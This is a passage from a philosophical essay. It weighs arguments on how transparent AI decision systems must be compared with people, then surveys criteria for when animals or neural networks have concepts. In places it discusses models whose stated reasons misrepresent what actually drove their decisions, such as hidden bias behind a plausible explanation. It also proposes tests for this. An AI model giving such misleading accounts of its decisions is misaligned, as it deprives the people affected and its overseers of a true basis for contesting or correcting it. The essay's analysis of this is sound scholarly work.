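Zerilli and colleagues draw on findings of this kind to defend opaque decision software. They don't object to a right to an explanation, and they say that there should be one. Their target is the demand that machines reveal their inner workings when people don't have to. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises and a conclusion:

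1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

To support the first premise, they cite research showing that judges' findings of fact are about as vulnerable to prejudicial publicity as jurors'. They also quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven one. People may leave such influences out of the reasons they give afterwards, sometimes without knowing it.

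Zerilli and colleagues describe the explanations people do provide using three stances from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The physical stance explains behaviour by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how the parts of a system work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, the intentional explanation is enough for nearly everyone, and a list of her brain states would be useless. Zerilli and colleagues argue that software used for the same kinds of decision should give the same kind of explanation. One of their examples, from car insurance, is telling a driver that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night.

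This is a good argument about the form of an explanation, because the driver can act on that sentence but not on a million weights. But an explanation in everyday terms can still be false. If the software had really reacted to her postcode, she could stop driving at night and still pay the same price. Evidence that people often misreport their reasons doesn't make such an error harmless. It could equally support checking people more strictly, as courts do when they suspect a pretext.

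Zerilli and colleagues accept some of this. They want the strictest audits wherever the stakes are high, whether a person or a machine decides, and would probably accept stricter rules for machines if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. They see no similar case for holding machines to a stricter standard of transparency, because as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

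### When beliefs and goals are not enough

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that algorithms should, by default, meet a higher standard of transparency than people. It starts from the principle, which Zerilli and colleagues share, that a decision should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. An algorithm's design is often easier to study and change than a brain, which also makes its designers more responsible for what the algorithm does.

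They illustrate the need for design explanations with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which sent a wrong signal about the plane's angle. It is accurate to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but this omits the fact engineers most needed to know, that a single faulty sensor could produce the "belief".

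The same is true of people, as Günther and Kasirzadeh recognise. Someone with a neurological disorder may shout obscenities without meaning to, and the disorder explains this better than any belief or desire. So Günther and Kasirzadeh are in effect applying one principle, transparency where feasible, to both people and algorithms, and the standard is higher for algorithms because more transparency is possible. Zerilli and colleagues could also reply that passengers and crash investigators need different explanations, since they already say that an explanation can suit one audience and fail another.

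Engineers had designed the system involved in the crash part by part, so the case doesn't show that looking inside a neural network would be equally informative. Methods for looking inside one can give conflicting results, as with the pool-table neuron that was also a horse neuron. But the feasibility argument doesn't depend on looking inside. Matton and colleagues could repeat their nursing question dozens of times, whereas no one could put one case to a judge that often without her remembering it. It is far easier to test whether a stated reason affected a language model's decision than a person's, and this seems to me the most practical reason to expect more of the model.

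Their other argument concerns systems for which no intentional explanation is available. They imagine an image network with 1,200 input features, the colours of pixels, which it combines into further features. One that helps it decide whether a picture contains a dog might be

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

Nobody knows how to express this as a belief about dogs. A tool such as LIME might give a readable approximation, but no one could verify that it captured what the feature represents. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box and conclude that the intentional stance doesn't apply to it and that only a design explanation is left.

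The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. Dennett's test is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system lets us predict its behaviour, and he doesn't require a belief for every internal part. Mary has beliefs about mortgages even though her neurons don't. If "it takes the animal for a dog because of the muzzle" predicted the network's answers on new pictures, the intentional stance would apply, however strange the features inside. Experiments like those on simulatability can test whether it does. A system that failed them would be a proper black box, and a formula that nobody can interpret would do little to explain it.

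### What the hidden part might contain

Hill grants the first premise, that machines are as transparent as people, but rejects the second. He argues that we accept limited transparency in people because the processes they can't report are stable, similar from one person to another, and reasonably safe, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals. He mentions the fear that an advanced system might follow its instructions in a way that destroys humanity. He also has a more ordinary worry about discrimination, which is that people tend to be prejudiced in familiar ways, while a machine might develop new prejudices and give plausible reasons that obscure them.

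GPT-3.5's bias against the rich in the bake sale question gives some support to the point about unfamiliar biases, since an auditor is unlikely to have looked for it first. Hill's claim about people is less secure, because Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that prejudice can be hidden even from the person who has it. Uniformity can also favour the machine. Two loan officers may have different hidden biases, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so what testers learn about one copy largely holds for the others until the developer replaces the model.

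Hill thinks that how much explanation we should demand depends on how dangerous and unpredictable the hidden process is, and that being human doesn't matter in itself. He says his position therefore isn't a double standard either. It would allow a well-tested model that sorts post to explain very little, and it would demand more of a new kind of human whose motives nobody understood.

*All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that a decision system should give justifying reasons, which help people understand why its decision is correct, rather than motivating ones. It claims that this serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision better than transparency does. This seems right for a single patient. The man with flu needs evidence that he has flu, and the doctor's habit matters little to him. But a system can make a series of decisions that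 are each defensible and still favour one group whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. GPT-3.5's choices between two nursing candidates fit that description. Justifying each choice would not have revealed the pattern, so somebody also has to test which reasons produced the choices.

### Reasons as commitments

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) disputes the first premise. Peters accepts that people often don't know why they decided as they did. But he argues that people who give a reason also commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, and that others will criticise them if they don't. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will try to treat that as a ground for rejection next time. Her statement may have been false about the first decision and still become a good guide to later ones. Philosophers use the term "mindshaping"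 for this process, in which people shape their own minds to fit what they have said about them.

The argument runs as follows:

1. People who state a reason tend to bring their later decisions into line with it.
2. The programs that explain an AI system's decisions can't change how that system decides.
3. So a person's stated reasons can become more accurate over time in a way that the explanations of an AI system can't.

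Peters illustrates the second premise with software that predicts whether a convict will reoffend. Suppose the software relies on ethnicity, but a separate explanation program gives age as the reason because age is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will often predict the output, but unless a programmer corrects it, it will remain wrong in cases where the correlation doesn't hold. By contrast, a human official who gave age as her reason could start to decide by age.

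To support the first premise, Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants saw the same pairs again, they kept choosing the face they had originally rejected and then defended. In a study of political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues gave participants false feedback about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the feedback and defended the opposite of their original view, and the change was still there a week later, especially in those who had given reasons.

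These studies show that choices and attitudes can shift to fit what people believe they chose. They don't test whether a person who cites earrings goes on to prefer women with earrings. Some of the shift may happen without reasons. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences. The larger effect among people who gave reasons supports Peters's view, though those who argued for a position may have been the ones who found it more convincing.

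He also argues that people rarely accuse each other of acting inconsistently with their stated reasons, which suggests that most people live up to them. But such accusations would be rare even if inconsistency were common, because people rarely check. A rejected applicant, for example, doesn't see the recruiter's other decisions, and it may take a lawsuit to collect them.

Even if the first premise is true, regulation can affect only later decisions. Peters acknowledges that people can't change what caused a past one. The applicant whom the recruiter has already rejected still has a false account of why, and if the true cause was her age, the recruiter's later consistency won't help her. Peters also doesn't claim that human explanations predict better overall than explanations of AI systems, only that they sometimes do. He knew of no study that had compared how well the two predict.

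### Do models follow the reasons they state?

The second premise fits LIME, which can't alter the classifier it explains. It fits a language model less well, because the same network writes the explanation and makes the next decision, and within a conversation the explanation is part of its input. When GPT-4 stated a rule for "wudsy" and then labelled more objects, the rule may have guided the labels, though Peters says explanations of AI decisions can't do this.

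To test whether a model regulates itself in this sense, researchers could have it reject a job applicant and give a reason, such as lack of experience. They would then have it judge new applicants under several conditions, choosing applicants for whom experience and the likely real influence, such as age, point to different decisions.

| What the model sees before the new applicants | What the condition tests |
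|---|---|
| Nothing | How it decides without any earlier statement |
| Its first decision, without a reason | Whether the decision alone changes later ones |
| Its first decision and its stated reason | Whether stating the reason adds anything |
| The same decision and reason, attributed to someone else | Whether any text with this reason would have the same effect |
| The same decision, with a reason it never gave presented as its own | Whether it adopts a false account of itself |

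If the model's decisions fit the stated reason for 60% of the new applicants in the first two conditions and 85% in the third, giving the reason would have made its later decisions more predictable. If the figure were also 85% when the reason came from someone else, the model would be following whatever the conversation contained, much as GPT-6-astra followed nearly every redefinition in its prompt. An observer who only wanted to predict the model could still rely on this behavior, but it would not be the kind of commitment Peters describes. The last condition is a version of choice blindness, and a model that adopted the planted reason would resemble the people who defended a face they had rejected.

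A further test would check whether the model still follows its stated reason in a new conversation. A recruiter can remember what she told an applicant the day before, and a colleague can remind her. A model in a new conversation has no access to its earlier explanation unless someone has stored it or trained the model on it. It might say it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, follow that reason for the rest of the conversation, and go back to judging by age in the next. An applicant who gained more experience because of that explanation would then be relying on a reason that no longer affected the model's decisions.

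## What must a system be able to do before it counts as having a concept?

Testing whether a model sticks to "lack of experience" as its reason assumes that the model has a concept of experience. Correct labels are weak evidence that it does, because even very simple things respond differently to different inputs. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, but it has no concept of cold. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" only at red things, but if that is all it can do about them, it doesn't seem to have a concept of red.

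People also sort things without having concepts of the categories. English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", but as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, they may have no representation of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought. Philosophers have therefore looked for a further ability that separates having a concept from merely sorting.

### New combinations

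The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that having a concept requires being able to combine it with one's other concepts. If someone can think that the wolf is hungry, and also has a concept of being asleep, she must be able to think that the wolf is asleep. If she can think about the dog too, she must be able to think that the dog is hungry. Philosophers call this requirement the generality constraint. It implies that a thinker with concepts of m things and n properties can form all m × n thoughts that apply one of the properties to one of the things.

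Evans argued that thinking "the wolf is hungry" uses two abilities, one for thinking about the wolf and one for thinking about hunger, and that the thinker must be able to use each in other thoughts. If a creature could never think anything else about the wolf, or think of anything else as hungry, nothing would show that its thought had two parts, because a single response to hungry wolves would explain its behaviour equally well.

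A researcher can test whether a system can recombine its concepts by teaching it some combinations of animals and properties and trying it on the rest. With 10 animals and 10 properties, a system that stores every combination separately has 100 things to learn, while a system with recombinable concepts has 20. The researcher can't run this test on the husky classifier, because it has only two outputs and no way to combine them.

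Taken strictly, the generality constraint may exclude people, because it would require them to be able to think that the number seven is hungry, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can. It may also exclude most animals, but Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that even some invertebrates satisfy every version of it worth having. He agrees that a creature must be able to think before it can have concepts, and he uses the Australian digger wasp to show what this requirement could rule out. The wasp builds a tower above the hole where she lays her eggs and stops when it is three times her body length. If this measurement only triggers the next step in building and can't be used in any other thought, it is hard to call it a concept of three body lengths.

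Insects could satisfy a weaker recombination requirement, under which each concept must combine with some others but need not combine with all of them. Honeybees that have found flowers signal to their nestmates the direction and distance of the flowers, and they can pair many directions with many distances. This shows that a bee's representation has parts, but not that a bee can think about whatever it likes. Free recombination can't be sufficient for having concepts, because a jukebox accepts any letter with any number and has no concepts.

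The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), requires the ability to use a representation when nothing in the surroundings prompts it, which the jukebox can't do. A person can think about snow in July and decide to buy boots. A researcher could test an ape for this ability by checking whether it fetches a tool from another room to reach food that is out of sight. But independence from the surroundings comes in degrees. Hunger may have prompted the ape, and something prompts most human thoughts too, so anyone whose theory relies on this ability has to say how much independence is enough.

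### What follows from a judgement

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, compares the parrot to a piece of iron, which rusts in wet surroundings but not dry ones. If reliable sorting were enough for having a concept, the iron would have a concept of wetness. The parrot reliably says "That's red", but it doesn't treat this as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet", or implying "That's coloured". In Brandom's view, a person who calls something red differs from the parrot because she commits herself to further claims and may have to defend the one she made.

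Brandom's requirement can be tested by asking a system what follows from a label, what the label excludes, and what would be a good reason for applying it. Language models can usually answer such questions, but they don't always apply the labels accordingly. GPT-4o, for example, used "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and just afterward correctly denied that the two words rhyme. Anyone who adopts the requirement would therefore also have to check whether a system's labels are consistent with the inferences it endorses.

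Critics ask which inferences count toward having a concept. If all of them did, two people who disagreed about whether wolves make good pets would have different concepts of a wolf, so they wouldn't be disagreeing about the same thing. If only some count, someone has to specify which. Some inferences are plausible candidates. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence that grasping division includes understanding that repeated division never takes a quantity to zero. Such an inference is much harder to find for "wolf" or "snow". Brandom's requirement also excludes animals and infants, since they can't take part in giving and asking for reasons.

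### Being wrong and noticing it

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion about animals through a different argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. To have a concept of a cat, a creature must be able to believe that something is a cat.
2. To have beliefs, it must understand that a belief can be false.
3. To understand this, it must grasp the contrast between what it believes and what is so.
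4. A creature can acquire that contrast only by communicating with others about a world they share.
5. So only creatures with language have concepts.

Davidson used surprise to support the second and third steps. If someone believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised because he realises his earlier belief was false. An animal might startle at something unexpected without any such thought. Davidson admitted he had no proof of the fourth step, though he couldn't see how else a creature could arrive at the idea of objective truth.

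Tests for a grasp of error in this sense rely on conversation. For example, a researcher can ask a child what she thought was in a box before she opened it, and whether she was right. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children don't seem to acquire an explicit concept of belief, one they can put into words, until they are between three and four. If Davidson is right that having any concept requires such an explicit concept of belief, a two-year-old who talks about dogs has no concept of a dog. Most people would sooner reject one of his premises, and the second is a good candidate because a creature might correct its mistakes without having any thoughts about belief.

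Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on animal minds, built on that possibility in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). He proposed that one may reasonably attribute a concept of X to an animal that meets three conditions:

1. It systematically tells some Xs from some things that aren't Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so.
3. It can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those mistakes.

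Allen keeps Davidson's connection between concepts and error but drops the requirement of language. An animal that goes back and corrects itself is treating its first response as possibly wrong about what the thing was. The test has to exclude correction by others. If a trainer withholds food after every wrong answer, the animal may improve without detecting its own errors. An image classifier may also improve this way during training, because the engineers' software compares each output with a label that people supplied.

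A simple device can meet the conditions, however. Suppose a spam filter checks which blocked messages the user later rescued and answered, and adjusts itself accordingly. It sorts, it finds some of its mistakes, and it improves as a result. The user's part in finding the mistakes doesn't disqualify the filter, because it gets only a trace of what the user did, just as an animal gets only traces of what is really there. So either the filter has a concept of spam or the three conditions are not sufficient, and the second seems more plausible.

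### How to test animals for a concept of death

Several years earlier, Allen had worked out experiments on animal concepts with the zoologist Hauser. Their paper, *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), starts from a study in which Herrnstein and colleagues taught pigeons to peck when a picture contained a tree. The birds pecked at pictures of distant trees and parts of trees, but not at pictures of similar-looking things such as celery or a vine on a wall. Many researchers cited the study as proof that pigeons have a concept of a tree.

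Allen and Hauser reply that a person could learn to pick distributors out of a heap of engine parts by their shape and still have no concept of a distributor. Someone who knows what distributors do can recognise one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a lookalike. Allen and Hauser therefore distinguish recognising a tree from recognising it *as* a tree. The pigeons recognised trees, perhaps through properties that merely accompany trees. To recognise something as a tree, a pigeon would need a representation of trees separate from the visual cues it uses to find them.

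Ants are their clearest example of recognition without a concept. Workers of one species carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, which presumably helps control disease. They find the dead by smell, and they treat almost any inoffensive object, even a living nestmate, as a corpse if a researcher has daubed it with oleic acid, a product of decay. In an ordinary nest, the things that smell of oleic acid are the dead ants, so the workers sort correctly. The same was true of the husky classifier on its training photos, where wolves and snow always appeared together.

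People use many signs of death and can change what they count as a sign. Since the invention of resuscitation, for example, they have treated the lack of a pulse as evidence of death but no longer as proof. Allen and Hauser conclude that people represent death separately from its signs. To test for such a representation in an animal, they look at whether it can use information from one sense or situation to guide its behaviour in another, and whether it revises what it treats as evidence after being misled.

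They propose a thought experiment for each. The first concerns vervet monkeys, whose mothers recognise the distress calls of their own infants.

1. Researchers record an infant's distress call while the infant is alive.
2. After the infant has died, they play the call from a hidden speaker near its mother.
3. They compare her reaction with her reaction when the infant was alive.
4. They compare mothers who saw a leopard take the infant with females who know only that it is gone.

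The second would work with many species.

1. Researchers drug one animal so that it loses consciousness and its vital signs weaken. They record how the others react, and the animal revives.
2. Some time later, they drug the same animal again.
3. They then drug a different animal.
4. As a control, they observe how the group reacts when it has other evidence of a death, such as having seen the killing.

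| Experiment | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded call | The mother looks towards the speaker as before | No evidence of a concept, but no evidence against one |
| Recorded call | She becomes agitated or searches | Either she thinks the infant is near, or the call of a dead infant surprises her |
| Recorded call | She stops responding within days | She treats the loss as final, which favours a concept of death over one of being missing |
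| Drug | The animals react the same way every time | They don't separate death from its signs, which counts against a concept |
| Drug | They change their reaction to both drugged animals, but still react normally to a death they saw | The strongest evidence for a concept |
| Drug | They change their reaction only to the first animal | Unclear: they may think that this animal is pretending |

The experiment with the recorded call can hardly produce evidence that a monkey lacks a concept, and the result that best supports her having one is that she doesn't respond to the call. But she may not have heard it, or may have taken it for another infant's. Allen and Hauser also need her to stop responding too quickly to have gradually learned to ignore the call, and their only evidence that such quick changes occur is Hauser's unpublished observations.

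The drug experiment is fairer, since one of its results would count against a concept. But even the result that would support a concept has a simpler explanation. A program could add up points for stillness, coldness and wounds, and treat an animal as dead above a certain total. After two revivals, it could give stillness fewer points while still responding to wounds. It would pass the test without representing death separately from these signs. To rule out such a program, researchers would have to show that the change spreads to other behaviour, for example that the animals also begin to answer recorded calls from a companion they saw lying still.

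A negative result would not always be decisive either. Allen and Hauser point out that the pigeons were never tested on accurate models of trees, which might have fooled them. But they also cite Allen's argument that mistakes about things outside a creature's normal experience don't count against its having beliefs and other mental states. The same argument could be used to defend the bird classifiers that missed a yellow crown on a blue jay, since no blue jay has one. The defence is weak here because the classifiers had a separate output for crown colour, meant to report the colour in the picture.

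### Unit tests for concepts

Allen and Hauser had to infer a separate representation from behaviour, but in a network researchers can look for one directly. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), wrote tests for concepts modelled on unit tests, which programmers run to check that each part of a program behaves as specified. They took their specification from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who required in a 1998 book that concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, serve as parts of thoughts and of each other, be learnable in many cases, and be the same for different people. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. They consider passing their tests necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's conditions.

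They generated pictures of simple shapes in three layouts, with three kinds of shape and two kinds of outline. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with an invented name and 1,000 training pictures. A "dax", for example, consists of smooth ovals in a horizontal layout, so the concept "dax" has "smooth", "oval" and "horizontal" as its parts. They ran four tests on five networks. Other developers had already trained three of these networks on large collections of images.

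| What the test is for | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels depend on the right visible features | Compared pictures that differed in one feature | About 98% of labels correct |
| "Horizontal" is the same concept in every combination | Trained a detector for it on some classes and tested it on others | About 75% correct after training on one class per concept, and better after training on more |
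| Removing one part leaves the others intact | Removed layout from the activations and ran detectors for all the parts | Layout usually near chance, the other parts mostly above 75% |
| The parts influence the label | Removed layout and looked at the label | All five networks failed: the labels still reflected the layout far more often than chance |

The first result depends partly on the training pictures. When 99% of the pictures in each class had the same colour, the networks with earlier training labelled 75% of pictures correctly once colour was no longer a guide, which is worse than 98% but far better than the 5.6% expected from guessing. When Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each class, the label that most of them chose for a new picture was the intended one only 63% of the time. Many confused smooth and fuzzy outlines. The researchers don't conclude that these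 people lacked the concepts, since someone can mistake a cat for a skunk and still have a concept of a cat. So accurate sorting is not necessary for having a concept, and the parrot suggests that it is not sufficient either.

The last two results in the table show that the detectors could no longer find the layout, yet the labels still depended on it. Both can be true because a network can store the same information along several directions in its activations. To remove a part, Lovering and Pavlick found the direction that best separated its values and set the component along it to zero. Suppose two units both respond to horizontal layouts, but the detector relies on the first and the label relies on the second. Setting the first unit to zero stops the detector from finding the layout but doesn't affect the label. Removing more directions didn't solve this problem, because accuracy then fell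 for all the parts, including those the researchers wanted to keep.

Another possibility is that the network represents a dax as a single unit alongside its parts, and uses only the unit to choose the label. On Fodor's account, this would be a problem, since "oval" would be detectable in the network without being a working part of "dax". Lovering and Pavlick looked for a compromise, in which early layers represent the parts and later layers combine them. If a label is right only when all three parts are right, and the mistakes are independent, its accuracy should be

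p(layout) × p(shape) × p(outline)

For instance, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 0.65. For most of the networks, the accuracy of the labels at each layer was close to what the combined detectors would have produced. But until the final layer, the labels and the detectors tended to be wrong about different pictures. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing will also disagree. They designed the tests for a whole system, including the tool for removing concepts, so a better tool could turn the failure into a pass without any change to the network.

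### Having the extension or the meaning

The detector for "oval" learned from examples of ovals, as a concept activation vector for "striped" learns from photos of stripes. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that such methods can't fully settle which concept a network has, because they define a concept by some of the things it applies to. He distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning. A network shows that it has the extension of "cat" when its activations separate cats from other things. To have at least part of the meaning, it must also represent how "cat" relates to other concepts, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur.

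This standard is deliberately modest and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. Räz thinks there is evidence that networks partly meet it. In one study he discusses, a network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars also developed a unit that responded to airplanes, although nobody had given it airplanes as a category. When a concept helps a network recognise several categories, Räz takes this as a sign that the network has learned how concepts are related.

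This may not be an inference in Brandom's sense. The network goes from evidence of an airplane to the label "hangar", but it need not be able to predict airplanes from the label. It may also rule out "kitchen cupboard" only because it must choose one label. A spam filter that uses the word "prize" to detect several categories of junk mail also shares a feature between categories. Shared features are therefore some evidence that a network connects concepts, but weaker evidence than answers to questions about what follows from what.

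Räz is mostly concerned that researchers may misname the feature. For example, they may call it "airplane" when the network is detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This resembles the philosopher W. V. Quine's problem about translation, because a set of examples that fits one meaning will also fit others. A method that picks the best match from a fixed list of names can also fail because the right name isn't on the list. Räz recommends using several methods that could fail in different ways, and testing them on artificial images whose features researchers have already labelled. He expects agreement between methods to raise confidence but not to prove anything.

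*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) questions the earlier assumption that a network must have learned human concepts if it performs a human task well. For example, a network that separates sweaters from shoes could label them well by using their overall shape, or details that people also notice, such as shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accident of the photos, such as the background.

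Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and he guesses that the useful non-human ones are more numerous. Engineers can adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, so its features can't all be accidents of the first set of photos. Tests with concept activation vectors suggest that some of those features correspond to human concepts. But a pattern of noise too faint for people to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, which should not happen if the network used only the features that people use.

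For a part of a network to represent a concept, Freiesleben requires that it respond to instances of the concept and that removing or altering it change how the concept figures in the network's predictions. He then applies this standard to claims that single units represent concepts. The study that introduced NetDissect matched units with objects by comparing the region of an image that activated the unit with the region where people had marked the object. If A and B are the two regions, the score is

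|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The study counted a unit as a match if it scored above 0.04. Two regions of 100 pixels each reach that score if they share only 8 pixels. Even the best examples it displayed scored no more than 0.30. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane", and in a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%.

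These figures are good reasons to doubt that a single unit stands for "airplane". Freiesleben goes further and suggests that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference. This doesn't follow, because when one unit is removed, others with the same function can compensate. Removing them all together may do much more damage than you would expect from removing each one alone. It would also show whether the network represents airplanes with many units, a question Freiesleben leaves open.

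### Features in language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply a similar standard in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and reach a more positive conclusion about language models. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels. At the level of concepts, a model connects different descriptions or pictures of the same thing. At the level of facts, it connects concepts, as in "Michael Jordan is a basketball player", and keeps track of changes. At the level of principles, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them.

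Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 using a sparse autoencoder. Beckmann and Queloz argue in steps that the feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge.

1. It becomes active for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it.
2. It reaches its highest values only for this bridge, though other bridges may activate it weakly. A feature for bridges in general would not behave this way.
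3. It influences what the model writes. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

The third step addresses the objection that a correlation alone doesn't show that the feature is *about* the bridge, since a model that compresses its training text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever the text is about. But the intervention is crude, because setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum shows what an extreme signal can do rather than how the model normally answers questions about San Francisco. Switching the feature off during such questions would be a better test, and closer to what Freiesleben asks for. If the model could still describe the bridge equally well, it would have to be using something else.

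The model's claim to be a bridge also bears on the idea that concepts can be used wrongly. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess a use as right or wrong, as they can with what a model writes. Others think the internal state must have the function of representing the bridge, so that its activation for anything else is an error. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. Beckmann and Queloz agree with the philosophers Mollo and Millière that training selects a model's internal states in a comparable way.

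This makes error possible but doesn't give the model an understanding of error. A broken thermostat also fails to perform its function without detecting the failure. The feature could therefore satisfy a theory based on functions but fail Davidson's requirement, and even Allen's, unless the model can detect that it has misapplied the feature and improve as a result.

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues illustrates the level of principles. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again at 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw 30% of the 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers and learned to answer the rest. The researchers found that it treated the numbers as positions on circles, much like hours on a clock. For numbers a and b, the score of a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

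cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because going once round the circle changes nothing. Disabling parts of this procedure damaged the network's answers as the researchers expected. A list of memorised sums would not have covered the pairs missing from training.

Beckmann and Queloz add that such procedures coexist with shallow shortcuts in the same model. A model may have a feature for the bridge and still answer a question by completing a familiar phrase. Evidence that a model has a concept is therefore not enough to show that it used the concept to assign a given label.

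### Using a map and making one

The network that learned addition modulo 113 can compute sums that weren't in its training data, but this doesn't show that it could work out a different operation from a few examples. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) turns this observation into a general argument about how much a system's representations reveal about its abilities.

Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding the shortest route. Both can find routes that nobody has asked for before, including some the mapmaker never considered. Both then receive reports on whether a path connects each of the 15 possible pairs of places in a new environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps the old map. Before the reports arrived, the two systems gave identical answers to every question about the old map, so no number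 of those questions could have revealed this difference.

The same is true of categories. Wu describes devices that may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and six possible rules for a category. Wu also gives a set of six labelled devices that identifies the rule, but four of them are enough:

| Rule | Gate only | Gate, shield and charge | Trigger, shield and charge | Trigger and gate |
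|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | no | no | yes | no |
| Trigger or gate, and charge | no | yes | yes | no |
| Trigger and no shield | no | no | no | yes |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | yes | no | no | yes |
| Charge and no shield | no | no | no | no |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | no | yes | yes | yes |

No two rows are the same, so the four labels determine the rule. One system could infer the rule from those labels. Another might apply the first rule perfectly to all 16 possible devices yet be unable to learn any other rule from examples, even if it could adopt each one when someone stated it in words. Wu therefore treats learning from a description, learning from observations, choosing what to observe, and remembering the result later as separate abilities.

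Wu applies these distinctions to Beckmann and Queloz's cases. The bridge feature is evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet recognises the bridge across different presentations, and the addition procedure is evidence that the small network can apply an operation to new numbers. Neither is evidence that a model can learn a new category from observations after training. To examine that ability, Beckmann and Queloz turn to ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In 2024, some systems solved ARC puzzles by combining a language model that proposed programs with software that tested them on the examples. Wu credits the whole system with such a solution, because success doesn't show what the language model could have done alone.

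Wu claims only that a good representation doesn't guarantee an ability to acquire others, and a possible counterexample is enough to show this. Wu can therefore simply stipulate a system that can't learn, though doing so would be a serious fault in an argument that real models can't learn. Wu also accepts that researchers may have independent grounds for thinking a model can learn, and that a model with fixed weights may still learn within a conversation.

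Allen's third condition, that the animal can learn to do better, suggests that a system must be able to learn before it can have a concept, though Wu doesn't say this. Suppose a vet loses the ability to learn anything new but keeps everything she knows. She can't get any better at telling dogs from wolves, but she plainly still has a concept of a dog. The spam filter also improved without having a concept, so learning from one's mistakes is better treated as evidence of a concept than as part of having one.

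### The evidence each requirement needs

The requirements differ in what a tester would have to observe. In the table, "sorting" means labelling examples, including new ones, and "internal organisation" means the representations and processes that produce the labels.

| Requirement | Sorting | Inference and recombination | Internal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recombine (Evans) | Can't separate one response from a thought with parts | The main test: new combinations of familiar concepts | Can show whether the same part recurs |
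| Use away from the stimulus (Camp) | Can't test it, because the example is the stimulus | Planning that involves absent things | Can show whether the representation is active without the stimulus |
| Grasp of consequences (Brandom) | Shows only whether labels respect the inferences | The main test: what follows and what is excluded | Not required |
| Grasp of error (Davidson) | Can't test it | Conversation about what seemed true and what was true | Not required |
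| Learning from one's own mistakes (Allen) | Shows improvement over time | Can show whether a correction spreads to other judgements | Can show whether the system or a trainer found the mistake |
| A representation separate from its signs (Allen and Hauser) | Shows a changed response after misleading evidence | Shows whether the change spreads to other behaviour | Needed to exclude a simple sum of signs |
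| Parts that act as causes (Fodor, Lovering and Pavlick) | Shows only that labels follow the right features | Shows whether a part is usable in new combinations | The main test: remove a part and look at the label |
| Meaning as well as extension (Räz) | Shows the extension, for the examples tested | Shows relations between concepts | Shared features give weak evidence of such relations |
| Response and functional role (Freiesleben) | Can't locate the part responsible | Can't locate it either | The main test: find the part and remove it |

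## What settles which concept a system has?

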